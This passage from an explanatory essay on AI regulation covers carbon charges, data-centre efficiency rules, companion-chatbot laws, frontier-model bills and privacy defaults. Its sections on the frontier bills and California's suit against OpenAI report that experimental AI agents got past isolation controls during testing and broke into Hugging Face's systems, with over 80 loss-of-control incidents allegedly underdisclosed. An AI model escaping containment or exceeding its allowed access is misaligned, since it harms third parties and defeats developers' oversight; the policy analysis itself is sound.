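Governments can also regulate consumers directly, for example by banning cars from city centres. Such a rule changes the system, but people may resent it as much as they resent shaming. Newswav reports the results of a survey by behavioural economist Katrin Schmelz and economist Sam Bowles, who asked more than 3,000 Germans about climate policies of this kind.

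Many people, including some who already tried to live sustainably, reacted badly to rules about how they travel, eat or heat their homes. Schmelz and Bowles argue that forcing people to act can weaken their own wish to protect the environment. This differs from the crowding out in the earlier experiments because here compulsion reduces people's willingness to act.

The negative response to climate rules was 52% stronger than the response to Covid-19 restrictions. People's memories of the pandemic may have softened, while the climate rules were still a threat, which could explain some of the difference.

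People objected less to rules they thought would work, respect their privacy and leave them free to choose. They also minded limits on short flights less than car bans, perhaps because Germans can take a train instead. Rules for producers often meet these conditions more easily, since an efficiency standard for boilers doesn't require home inspections. But producers may pass on the cost, and people may then object to the higher prices.

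Banning students from using chatbots at home, and monitoring their laptops to enforce the ban, would probably provoke the same resentment as a car ban. A rule on how AI developers obtain pictures for training could be enforced without monitoring users.

### How AI compares

The table compares AI with clothing and carbon emissions on the points that matter most for regulation.

| Feature | Clothing and carbon emissions | AI | Similar? |
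|---|---|---|---|
| Costs outside the price | Emissions, waste, danger to workers | Emissions, local air pollution, harm to artists | Yes |
| What buyers can see | Little about factories or power stations | Little about training data or data centres | Yes |
| Convenience | Cheap clothes and fossil fuels are easy to use | Chatbots are easy to use and often free | Yes |
| Number of suppliers | Hundreds of brands, thousands of factories and millions of emitters | A few developers make the leading models | No |
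| Speed of change | Factories and power stations last for decades | Products and their energy use can change greatly in a year | No |
| Agreement about the harm | Wide agreement about collapsing buildings and carbon dioxide | Wide agreement about invented citations, much less about jobs or education | Partly |
| Freedom to abstain | People can often buy other clothes, but may need a car | Some employers expect workers to use AI | Partly |
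| Source of the harm | Mostly production, which grows with sales | Partly use, and partly development before anyone uses the product | Partly |

The similarities explain why appeals to customers work poorly in all three cases. The differences affect which rules critics of AI should copy.

### Which lessons carry over

The lesson about carbon prices applies almost unchanged to AI's electricity use. Someone who sends a chatbot 20 prompts a day causes about 1.5 kg of carbon dioxide emissions a year. A government charge of $50 per tonne would come to less than eight cents, and hardly any user would change their habits to save that. The same charge on the emissions from all 155 TWh that AI-focused data centres used in 2025, assuming the same emissions per unit of electricity, would cost their operators about $2.6 billion a year and give them a strong reason to buy cleaner power or waste less of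 it. A general carbon price on power stations would have much the same effect without a special rule for AI.

A carbon price, like the formula for harm avoided, suits only harms that people can measure in a common unit, so it is a poor model for dealing with copied artwork or a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. A charge on each prompt would also not cover harms that occur before anyone uses a product, such as break-ins by AI agents during tests.

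The factory-safety accord is a better model for these harms, because its inspectors go to the place where the danger arises. Outside inspectors could check a developer's training data or the isolation of its test systems, and return to see whether it had corrected any faults. A few developers would be much easier to inspect than 1,773 factories. But a government that can pass a law has no reason to rely on a voluntary contract, since the most careless developer might refuse to sign.

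Having few suppliers also gives each one more influence over the rules. A government may be tempted to spare companies based in its own country, as France's critics accuse it of doing. Users could then switch to a developer the rule doesn't cover, leaving the total harm unchanged.

Rules that apply to only some places have a similar weakness. For decades, rich countries set quotas on textile imports from particular countries. According to the Roosevelt Institute, production moved from countries with quotas, such as Japan, to countries without them, such as Thailand and Indonesia. A local ban on data centres could likewise move them to places without a ban.

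Maitra and colleagues mention a proposal for carbon labels to help users choose efficient AI products. The climate evidence suggests that such labels would probably achieve little without a carbon price or a standard. They would be even less useful to employees whose company has already chosen the software.

A duty to investigate harm also needs a penalty for causing it. The EU's due diligence directive requires large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains. But as Doherty points out, in February 2026 the EU removed the common civil liability rules that would have helped victims claim compensation. A law that required AI developers to assess their risks but left injured people with no practical way to claim compensation would have the same weakness.

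AI develops so quickly that copying the details of older rules is risky. The French law took more than two years to pass and sets its range of charges as far ahead as 2030. That may suit T-shirts, which change little from year to year. But if a law had capped energy per prompt at Google's level just before the company's reported 33-fold cut, a year later Google could have used 33 times as much energy per prompt as it needed and still complied.

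## How to write rules for AI developers and data centres

A campaign that wants a law has to ask for something more definite than "regulate AI". Legislators need to know what a company must do, who will check, and what happens if the company doesn't do it. Five steps turn a complaint into a rule:

1. Name the harm and the party that can prevent it most cheaply.
2. Choose an instrument, such as a standard, a charge or a ban.
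3. Set a threshold that an outsider can measure.
4. Give somebody the power and staff to inspect, and set penalties that cost more than complying.
5. Fix a date for reviewing the rule.

Answering the earlier questions about who can stop a harm completes the first step. The answers were data-centre operators for electricity demand, and developers for teenagers' dependence on chatbots and break-ins by AI agents during tests.

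### Choosing an instrument

| Instrument | What speaks for it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | It is cheap, and gives regulators the figures they need for stronger rules | People who see the information may be unable to act on it |
| Performance standard | Companies can look for the cheapest way to reach the required result | It needs a good measure and goes out of date |
| Approval before release | It can prevent harm that nobody could undo later | It is slow, and only as good as the agency's tests |
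| Liability | It can cover harms that legislators didn't foresee | It comes after the harm, and somebody has to prove the cause |
| Charge | It rewards companies for every reduction, even below the legal limit | It suits only harms that people can measure in a common unit |
| Ban | Everyone can understand it | It gives up the product's benefits and may push the harm elsewhere |

Regulators have tried most of these approaches in older industries. *Regulation Works*, an online essay on the history of industrial rules, argues that car buyers mostly compare price, fuel economy and styling, and rarely check crash-test ratings. Information alone therefore did little for safety, and the United States required seat belts in new cars from 1968.

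Approval before release had a major success with thalidomide, a drug that many countries allowed pregnant women to take for morning sickness. Frances Kelsey, an official at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for more safety data and never approved it. At least 10,000 children were born with severe defects in countries that had approved it.

Liability worked against tobacco companies only after American states sued to recover what they had spent on treating sick smokers. Smokers who sued had to prove what had caused their own illness, and the companies could answer that the smokers had chosen to smoke. By 1998, 46 states had reached a settlement worth $206 billion over 25 years. That was 34 years after the Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer.

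The essay selects cases in which rules succeeded, so it can't show how often rules fail. It does show that the kind of regulation should suit the harm. Requiring approval makes sense when a mistake is irreversible, but it would be a clumsy way to make data centres use less electricity.

### Thresholds, penalties and review dates

Laws on the most capable AI models usually define them by the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A developer can calculate this number in advance, and an inspector can check it against the developer's records. But it doesn't measure how dangerous a model is. Developers keep learning to do more with less computing, so a new model just under the threshold may be more dangerous than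 an old one above it.

Small differences in a rule's wording can matter as much as the numbers in it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's and New York's laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from earlier in 2026. The state laws count deaths, injuries or damage towards a "catastrophic risk" only if they come from a single incident, a condition the federal draft didn't have. If a model contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate incidents, the draft could have covered them but the state laws would not. However, the draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, so a small company with a dangerous model would not have been covered.

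Penalties have to be large enough to change a company's calculation. For a company that cares only about money, the test is:

expected penalty = chance that the regulator catches a violation × size of the penalty

Suppose a developer has promised in its published safety plan to isolate its test systems, that doing so costs $5 million, and that the regulator has a 50% chance of noticing if it doesn't. SB 53 sets a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, so the expected penalty for one violation is at most $500,000, and the developer saves money by breaking its promise. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine is $900 million, and the expected penalty is up to $450 million. Companies also worry about their reputation and about court orders, but if a fine is lower than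 the cost of complying, they can treat it as a fee for breaking the rule.

A review date protects against thresholds that go out of date. The law should also state what happens if legislators do nothing by then. Companies that dislike the rule have a reason to delay the review if the rule would otherwise lapse, and a reason to take part if it would continue. Japan's Top Runner programme for appliances and cars instead bases each new efficiency standard on the best product already on the market. A similar rule for AI would have tightened as energy per prompt fell.

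### Electricity use by data centres

Several companies may share responsibility for one data centre. *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) reports that specialist firms often build and run the site with money from investment funds and lease it to a technology company. This makes it hard to say who should answer for its electricity use. A rule can avoid the problem by applying to whoever holds the grid connection, since the electricity company already meters that customer.

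Reporting rules should come first, because a regulator can't set a sensible standard without knowing how much electricity data centres use now. The EU requires large data centres to report their use of energy, water and renewable power. Its AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation, which legal analysts argue must include each model's known or estimated energy consumption. Still, Tanner and colleagues find that technology companies face few requirements to publish figures that outsiders can compare and verify.

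A loosely worded reporting duty lets each company choose its most flattering figure. A company can report the figure for the median prompt, which hides the effect of a few very long ones, or leave out training. It can also report "market-based" emissions, which give it credit for renewable power it has bought, perhaps from far away, instead of "location-based" emissions, which reflect the power stations on the local grid. A good rule would require companies to report the mean as well as the median, list training separately, and disclose location-based emissions.

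The next step is an efficiency standard. The usual measure is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = all electricity the data centre uses ÷ electricity its computing equipment uses

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total energy use divided by the energy used by its computing equipment. A perfect score is 1, with no energy used for cooling or other overheads. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act, as passed in 2023, sets a limit of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026. A data centre that reduced its PUE from 1.33 to 1.2 while doing the same computing would use about 10% less electricity.

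AI-focused data centres used 155 TWh in 2025. If they all became 10% more efficient, they would save 15.5 TWh, assuming demand stayed the same. That is about 35 times the 0.44 TWh that 100 million light users could save by giving up chatbots.

PUE can also be misleading. Suppose a data centre uses 100 GWh a year for computing and 33 GWh for everything else, so its PUE is 1.33. It then buys better chips that do the same work with 80 GWh. Its total use falls from 133 to 113 GWh, but its PUE rises to 1.41 because the overheads are now a larger share of the total. A regulator who looked only at PUE would penalise a 15% saving. Servers use about 75% of the electricity in large data centres designed for AI, so a standard should also measure how much useful computing they do per kilowatt-hour.

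### Whether demand cancels the saving

Greater efficiency can lead people to use more of a product, which economists call the rebound effect. If *R* is the share of the saving that extra use cancels, the formula becomes:

actual saving = 15.5 TWh × (1 − *R*)

With a rebound of 50%, the saving is 7.75 TWh, still about 18 times as much as the boycott could save. The two savings would be equal only at a rebound of 97%.

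The size of the rebound depends on what limits the growth of AI. If price is the limit, the rebound should be small. Suppose electricity makes up a tenth of the cost of running AI. A 10% efficiency gain then lowers the total cost by only 1%. If customers respond by using 1% more AI, the rebound is about 9%, and the saving is still 14.1 TWh.

If the grid connection limits how many chips a data centre can run, extra computing could cancel out all the energy saved by greater efficiency. An operator with a 100-megawatt connection that cuts power use per chip by 10% can run 11% more chips and still draw 100 megawatts. Long waits for grid connections make this a serious possibility, though a consumer boycott has the same weakness.

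Between 2015 and 2019, the work done by data centres almost tripled, but their electricity use stayed roughly flat because they became more efficient. Even then, efficiency gains only offset the growth, and they have since failed to keep up with it. Legislators who want total emissions to fall should therefore combine an efficiency standard with a charge on carbon or a limit on emissions.

Some harms depend more on *when* a data centre uses electricity than on how much it uses in a year. In a field trial at an Oracle data centre, software slowed or paused less urgent work when the grid was under strain. This cut the site's power use by 25% for three hours while maintaining service quality. A rule could require new data centres to be able to do the same, which would reduce the need to build power stations just to meet demand in a few busy hours.

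Governments can also attach such conditions to the subsidies they already give. Tanner and colleagues report that Texas was set to spend over $1 billion on subsidies for data centres in 2025, and that Virginia offered $732 million in 2024. A state can withhold a subsidy until the operator proves that it has met the standard.

### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws on companion chatbots. It binds the company that operates the chatbot and combines several instruments:

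- The operator must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise.
- It must have and publish a procedure for conversations about suicide or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service.
- If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images.
- From July 2027, it must report each year how often it referred users to crisis services.
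- People whom a violation injures can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The right to sue is valuable because people can use it without waiting for a busy regulator to act. The three-hour limit is easy to measure, but a teenager who talks to a chatbot for two and a half hours every morning and again every evening may never receive a reminder. Total time per week or late-night use might be a better measure of dependence.

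The words "if it knows" leave a larger gap, because a company can avoid some duties by not finding out how old its users are. Another California law, passed in 2025, should narrow this gap. From 2027, it will require operating systems to tell apps which age group a user belongs to, and it will treat a company that receives this information as knowing the user's age. New York's law on AI companions avoids the problem by requiring reminders for users of all ages. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

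Newer proposals would regulate design more closely. In June 2026, a Democratic and a Republican senator introduced the SAFE KIDS Act, which would require design guardrails and parental settings on chatbots, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Unveil New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children* (2026). Parental settings help most when parents know about the chatbot and have time to manage it, so they work better as an addition to safe design than as a substitute.

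Chatbots are harder to inspect than data centres. Belli (2026) points out in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that researchers can study a social network partly from outside, whereas only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Belli co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and saw platforms restrict outside research when access depended on their goodwill. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising, and Twitter began charging academics for data that had been free. A law on chatbots should therefore give approved researchers a right to study conversation records, with strict protection for users' privacy.

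Even with good access to data, researchers would need to interpret the figures carefully. A rise in crisis referrals reported under SB 243 could mean that more users are in distress, or that the chatbot has become better at recognising distress. Researchers would need to compare users before and after a design change, or compare similar users of products with different designs.

### The most capable models

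As of 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on the most capable AI models, none of which had become law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them, and the table adds the EU AI Act.

| Rule | Who tests the model? | Approval before release? | What else is distinctive? |
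|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Independent organisations | No | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Independent organisations | Yes | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | No licence, but tests before internal or external use | Government safety standards, liability, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
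| EU AI Act (law) | Mainly the developer | No | Fines, and power to restrict or recall a model |

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act's timetable allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. The delays to the Act that the Commission proposed in late 2025 mainly concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. But Belli observes that both the EU Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on companies to assess themselves. The company chooses the method and decides what counts as harmful behaviour. EU food law, by contrast, defines what "safe" means, and public authorities take their own samples.

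The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the food model. Its evaluators would work for the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that failed to meet the government's standards. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of another proposed framework, supports using government evaluators. It argues that a government team might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers to assess. The paper also warns that an approval requirement is effective only to the extent that the agency has enough staff and equipment to keep up with new models.

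July's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a useful test of the bills. The agents came from experimental models that OpenAI was still evaluating, so a licence required only for public release would have come too late. A rule that also covers internal use is more likely to catch such a danger, but it should state that internal use includes the developer's own security tests, because a company could otherwise argue that testing a model isn't using it.

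The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how quickly a model's capabilities grow, or how much a developer puts into building one, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, which would be mid-2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Emergency orders to stop a dangerous model would be available almost at once.

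The bill's three sponsors also need more support. Only one of them, Celeste Maloy, is a Republican, though the other two bills have no formal Republican backer. Meanwhile, a White House body called the SI Force has told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An order like this can work faster than a law, but a later administration can drop it just as quickly.

### California's suit against OpenAI

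On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, which involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state relies on two existing general laws. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

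OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems. The dispute is over whether the company is legally to blame. Bonta says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of poor security (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Foreseeability matters in most kinds of liability because it is hard to blame a company for failing to prevent something nobody could have expected.

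Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public. The state says the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that every major AI developer faced it, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If every major developer does face the problem, that supports a rule covering all developers more than it supports excusing OpenAI.

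The state wants court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices, the return of any money it gained improperly, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm. The size of the penalties would depend on what the court counts as a violation:

- If each of 80 incidents were one violation by both defendants, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. At revenue of $30 billion a year, OpenAI would earn that in about seven minutes.
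- If each of a million misled Californians were one violation, the total would be 1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

These are illustrations rather than predictions, but they show why companies and courts find it hard to plan around a general law. The court orders may matter more than the money, because a judge could order OpenAI to isolate its test systems better and then punish it if it disobeyed.

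The case also shows how much liability depends on evidence. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. A duty to report every loss of control would have given the state much of the evidence it sought without a dispute. The SAFE AI Act's liability rules cover unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties. Under these rules, a victim such as Hugging Face should have a simpler case, because it would not need to show that the developer had deceived anyone.

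After the controversy over California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, but before the attack, several state bills put more weight on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The suit suggests that transparency and liability work better together, since disclosure rules bring out the facts and liability gives companies a reason to act on them.

### How rules fail

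**Vague duties.** *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators considered a duty of care for AI companies in September 2026. A duty of care, which requires a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, can cover dangers that nobody has listed, but establishing what "reasonable" means may take years of lawsuits. A duty is probably too vague if every company reports that it complies but their practices differ widely. Legislators can keep the general duty and add a few specific ones, such as isolating security tests from the internet.

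Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in Congress in 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result, but evaluators who wanted to be rehired would still have had a reason to be lenient.

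Anthropic called the policies sensible. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Companies know things that legislators need to learn, so their involvement doesn't prove that a bill is bad. Applying the draft to past incidents is a practical way to check it. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents reached five customer datasets, which is far below the draft's threshold, so to block the models involved, the government would have had to show that they might soon do something much worse.

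A weak national rule can do harm if it overrides stronger state ones. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The first version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was narrower. According to the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged the Senate to set a minimum that states could exceed. By December, none of the three main bills overrode stronger state laws.

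Drafters can find this failure before a bill passes by listing every state duty the bill would cancel next to the federal duty that would replace it. Where a state duty has no replacement, the public would lose a protection. The list should also include state laws on other subjects. The Great American AI Act would have left state laws on companion chatbots alone, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* explains, but a careless phrase could easily have covered them.

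**Relocation.** Strict state rules, like local bans, may push data centres to a neighbouring state that offers subsidies. Requests for grid connections give an early sign, because developers apply years before they build. If requests fall inside the state and rise just across the border, the rule is probably moving the harm. A standard that applies to everyone on the same grid makes relocating to avoid the rules harder.

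Victims and journalists often discover violations before an understaffed regulator does. An agency should therefore publish how many inspections it carried out and who first discovered each violation. If the agency is almost never first, it needs more staff or better access, whatever its legal powers.

### Foreign competitors and downloadable models

Marcus expected people to object to his boycott on the grounds that China would carry on anyway. The same objection applies to regulation, but it has little force against rules on what companies may *sell*. The EU AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU, just as American safety rules apply to imported cars. A Chinese companion chatbot that serves teenagers in California has to meet the same requirements as an American one.

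Efficiency rules might even help the country that adopts them, because a country short of electricity gains from doing more computing with what it has. New high-voltage lines in the United States and the EU can take over a decade to get permission, while China added more than 400 gigawatts of power capacity in a single year.

Limits on what companies may develop are a harder case than rules on what they may sell. If the United States slowed the growth of its models' capabilities and China did not, American developers could lose their lead, and the world might still get the dangerous models. This supports Marcus's call for a deal with China, provided each side can check that the other is complying. But the risk of falling behind isn't a reason to leave security tests unregulated, since a country gains nothing when its developers' agents break into its own companies. *Regulation Works* notes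 that industries have long predicted that safety rules would kill innovation, and that carmakers and drug companies survived. Those companies mostly faced rules on sale, so their survival offers less reassurance about limits on development.

Once people have downloaded a freely available model, its developer can't recall it, and users can remove its safeguards and run it on their own computers. A rule that covers only the company's website won't affect these users. The best time to act is therefore before release, which strengthens the case for testing models that developers plan to give away.

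Some rules still work after a model is released. A company that builds a companion app on a free model is the operator under California's law. Rules on a data centre's electricity use can apply whoever made the model, and a court can hold people liable for what they do with a model. These rules won't stop a determined criminal with a private copy or undo a release from a country without safety tests, but they cover businesses with many customers, which are easier to find and can affect far more people than most private users.

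Alice Cecile, a programmer and ecologist, doubts that boycotts and regulation will be enough. In *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough*, Cecile (2026) blames AI for surveillance, lost jobs, unpaid creators and carbon emissions, and understands why people refuse to use it. But she thinks that nobody can uninvent AI or boycott it out of existence, and that governments can "barely" regulate it in any way that matters. She thinks boycotts and rules might help, but that people will have to adapt to AI and set much higher goals for shaping what it becomes.

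Cecile is right if "work" means removing all of AI's harms, which no rule described here would do. Some of the harms she lists, such as the loss of whole occupations, also have no obvious threshold for an inspector to measure. But most successful regulation has had more modest effects. Carbon prices cut emissions by perhaps a tenth in the places that tried them, and the factory-safety accord in Bangladesh got locked exits opened without reforming the fashion industry. A rule that isolates security tests or cuts data centres' electricity use by 10% can be worth having even if Cecile's larger worries are justified.

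## How to set better defaults and offer alternatives

Changing a default can alter what millions of people do without persuading any of them. But for most AI products, the company that sells the product chooses the default.

### Why people keep defaults

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, test three explanations:

- **Effort.** Keeping the default takes no work, while leaving it may mean finding a menu or filling in a form.
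- **Implied advice.** People assume that whoever set the default recommends it. This works less well if they distrust that person or company.
- **Loss.** People treat the default as something they already have, so leaving it feels like giving something up.

A meta-analysis combined 58 comparisons between people who had to opt in to something and people who had to opt out of it, covering 73,675 participants. In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share of people who took it by 27 percentage points on average. The effect was clearly positive in 46 comparisons, unclear in ten and negative in two. It was larger for purchases and apparently smaller for environmental choices.

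Defaults worked better when they seemed to be recommendations or to reflect the status quo. The effort needed to opt out made no clear difference, but opting out was hard in few of the studies. Some governments have made it hard. Chile, for example, used to let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box, but later required a notarised statement.

A good default also saves attention. *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies* (Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people had 60 seconds to divide between a memory game and some sums with a pre-selected answer. When the pre-selected answer was right more often, they spent 26% less time on the sums, and their results improved by 18% on the sums and 22% on the game. A chatbot that starts with sensible privacy settings likewise helps even people who would have found the right ones themselves,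 because they don't have to spend time studying the menu.

### Evidence from electricity contracts

In the best-known field trial, Ebeling and Lotz (2015) randomly varied whether nearly 42,000 German households choosing an electricity contract had to opt in to renewable power or opt out of it (*Domestic uptake of green energy promoted by opt-out tariffs*). About 7% took the green contract when they had to opt in, and about 70% kept it when it was the default, according to Stanford News' *Stanford researcher identifies strategy to guide consumers to green energy choices*. Follow-up experiments suggested that people hadn't simply overlooked the default.

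The green contract cost very little extra, about $21 a year according to Stanford News and about ten euros according to Lotz's later account. In *How much can we nudge?*, he describes a study of roughly 11,000 air passengers who were paying to offset their emissions. A slider on the website started at a pre-set mix of expensive cleaner fuel and cheap tree planting. The pre-set mix was accepted by 43% of passengers, including one who paid €776, but acceptance fell as the price rose.

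The Swiss green tariffs from the first section show how long a default can last. The University of Warwick's *Making green energy the default choice can help tackle climate change* reports data from two suppliers with about 234,000 households and 9,000 businesses. At one supplier, the share of households on conventional power fell from 97% to 15% when the default changed, and 80% of households were still on the green tariff in the sixth year. Being on the green tariff didn't lead them to use more electricity. The suppliers didn't assign customers at random, so this is a before-and-after comparison, but it is hard to think of what else could have moved four-fifths of households at once.

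Automatic enrolment in pension savings has had less encouraging results. It quickly gets employees into a plan, but many later change jobs and withdraw the money. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, studied nine American plans and estimated that automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by only 0.6% of income. Researchers who measure only the first month of a new default can therefore greatly overestimate its lasting effect.

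### The dispute over publication bias

A 2022 review of 447 effects from nudge research found an average of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data and estimated 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, they estimated 0.12 (plausible range 0 to 0.43) and judged the evidence inconclusive.

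The research blog Data Colada criticised averaging such different nudges. Maier's team replied in the Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, agreeing that the differences matter. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) takes the criticism further. The corrected models assume that true effects spread evenly around their average. An average near zero then implies that nearly half of all nudges backfire, yet 91% of the published results are positive. Either researchers hid many failures, or most nudges do little and a few do a lot, but the data can't show which.

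Maier's result is a good reason to distrust a small study of a clever reminder, but a much weaker reason to doubt the German trial, which was very large and found a difference of 63 percentage points. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that journals had favoured large default effects, although their test is unreliable when results vary this much. Hardaker and colleagues, whose review found no average effect from unpaid climate measures, also left the question open for nudges. A campaigner can reasonably expect a default to work better than an appeal, but shouldn't promise ten times the uptake.

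### An example with ten million users

Suppose ten million people use a chatbot that can train on their conversations, and that they respond to a "don't train on my chats" setting as the German households did to green power:

- If the setting starts off, 10,000,000 × 7% = 700,000 people are protected.
- If it starts on, 10,000,000 × 70% = 7,000,000 people are protected.

The default protects 6.3 million more people. With the average effect of 27 percentage points, it would protect 2.7 million more.

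Evidence from websites suggests that the gap could be as wide as in Germany. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries for signals that tell AI developers not to train on the sites' content. When the company that runs a site's software switches the signal on by default, 60% to 95% of that company's sites carry it, compared with at most 2.1% when owners must switch it on themselves. At these rates, a protective default would protect 6 to 9.5 million out of ten million chatbot users, while a setting they had to switch on themselves would protect at most 210,000.

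Website owners choose their software, so some of this gap could reflect differences between owners. But one company, Shoptet, seems to have introduced its default in a single update in August or September 2026. Lawenda compared archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops from before and after the update, and 23 had gained the signal. Shoptet's template accounts for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list.

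The actual figure for a chatbot could differ. The German households were choosing a contract and saw both options, whereas many chatbot users never open the settings, so fewer than 7% might opt in. A company that gets less data because of a protective default could keep asking users to change their minds. It could also limit what the product does for users who have the protective setting on. IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* reports that Google users who opt out of broader reuse of their chats lose the continuity of their chat history.

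A default also achieves little when each person's saving is small. If a default moved 6.3 million people who each send 20 prompts a day to a model that uses a fifth of the energy, they would save about 22 million kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.014% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

### Defaults in current AI products

| Default | Who sets it | Why a firm may prefer the harmful setting | Safer default |
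|---|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | The developer, or the employer for a work account | Free data for better models | Off until the user agrees |
| AI features in search and office software | The software company, or the employer | Higher usage figures and prices | Off until the user asks |
| Larger or smaller model | The developer | A reputation for quality, and higher fees where it charges by use | Smaller, with an easy way to switch |
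| Protections for minors | The developer, the app store or the phone's maker | Fewer restrictions keep more users | On unless the user is known to be an adult |
| Prompts that prolong a chat | The developer | More time in the app, which helps to sell subscriptions and advertising | Off, especially in companion apps |

**Training on conversations.** *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six American developers it examined train on users' chats by default, and that some offer no way to opt out. Anthropic had been an exception, training its chatbot Claude on chats only if users agreed, but in August 2025 it announced that it would do so unless they objected (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*, checked the documentation of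 30 AI products in October 2026. Of the 29 to which the question applied, 18 let users opt out of training. Companies stated the default for only 40% of the privacy controls the team found, so even a careful user often can't tell what happens if they do nothing.

**AI features in existing software.** Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its consumer office plans and raised the annual price in Australia by A$40 or A$50, depending on the plan. In October 2025, Australia's competition regulator sued, alleging that the company had told 2.7 million subscribers to pay more or cancel, and had not mentioned a cheaper plan without Copilot. If all of them had done nothing and paid the higher price, Microsoft would have earned at least A$108 million more a year.

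**Model size.** The company's interest may match the public's here, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. In an experiment with 365 people (Klesel and Messer, 2026, *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*), an energy label raised the share who chose the smaller of two models from 4.7% to 39.3%. This effect is much larger than climate labels usually have, but participants had to choose a model, and most users of a real product never do. People who picked the smaller model were also less satisfied with it, which Klesel and Messer interpret as a placebo effect. Making the small model the default, without a label that makes people think they have settled for less, might avoid this.

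Patkar, Rani and colleagues (2026), in *From Perception to Action*, gave 11 volunteers a chatbot with three energy modes for five days. They sent 55.8% of their prompts in the most efficient mode. The most powerful mode handled fewer than a quarter of the prompts but accounted for about 89% of the estimated energy. Most of the possible saving therefore comes from keeping easy tasks off the largest model. The volunteers came from the researchers' own networks and saw energy figures all week, so ordinary users would probably save less.

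OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT would apply its under-18 settings when it couldn't tell a user's age. Some adults then have to prove their age, which takes time and reduces their privacy, but a teenager whose age is unclear gets the protections automatically.

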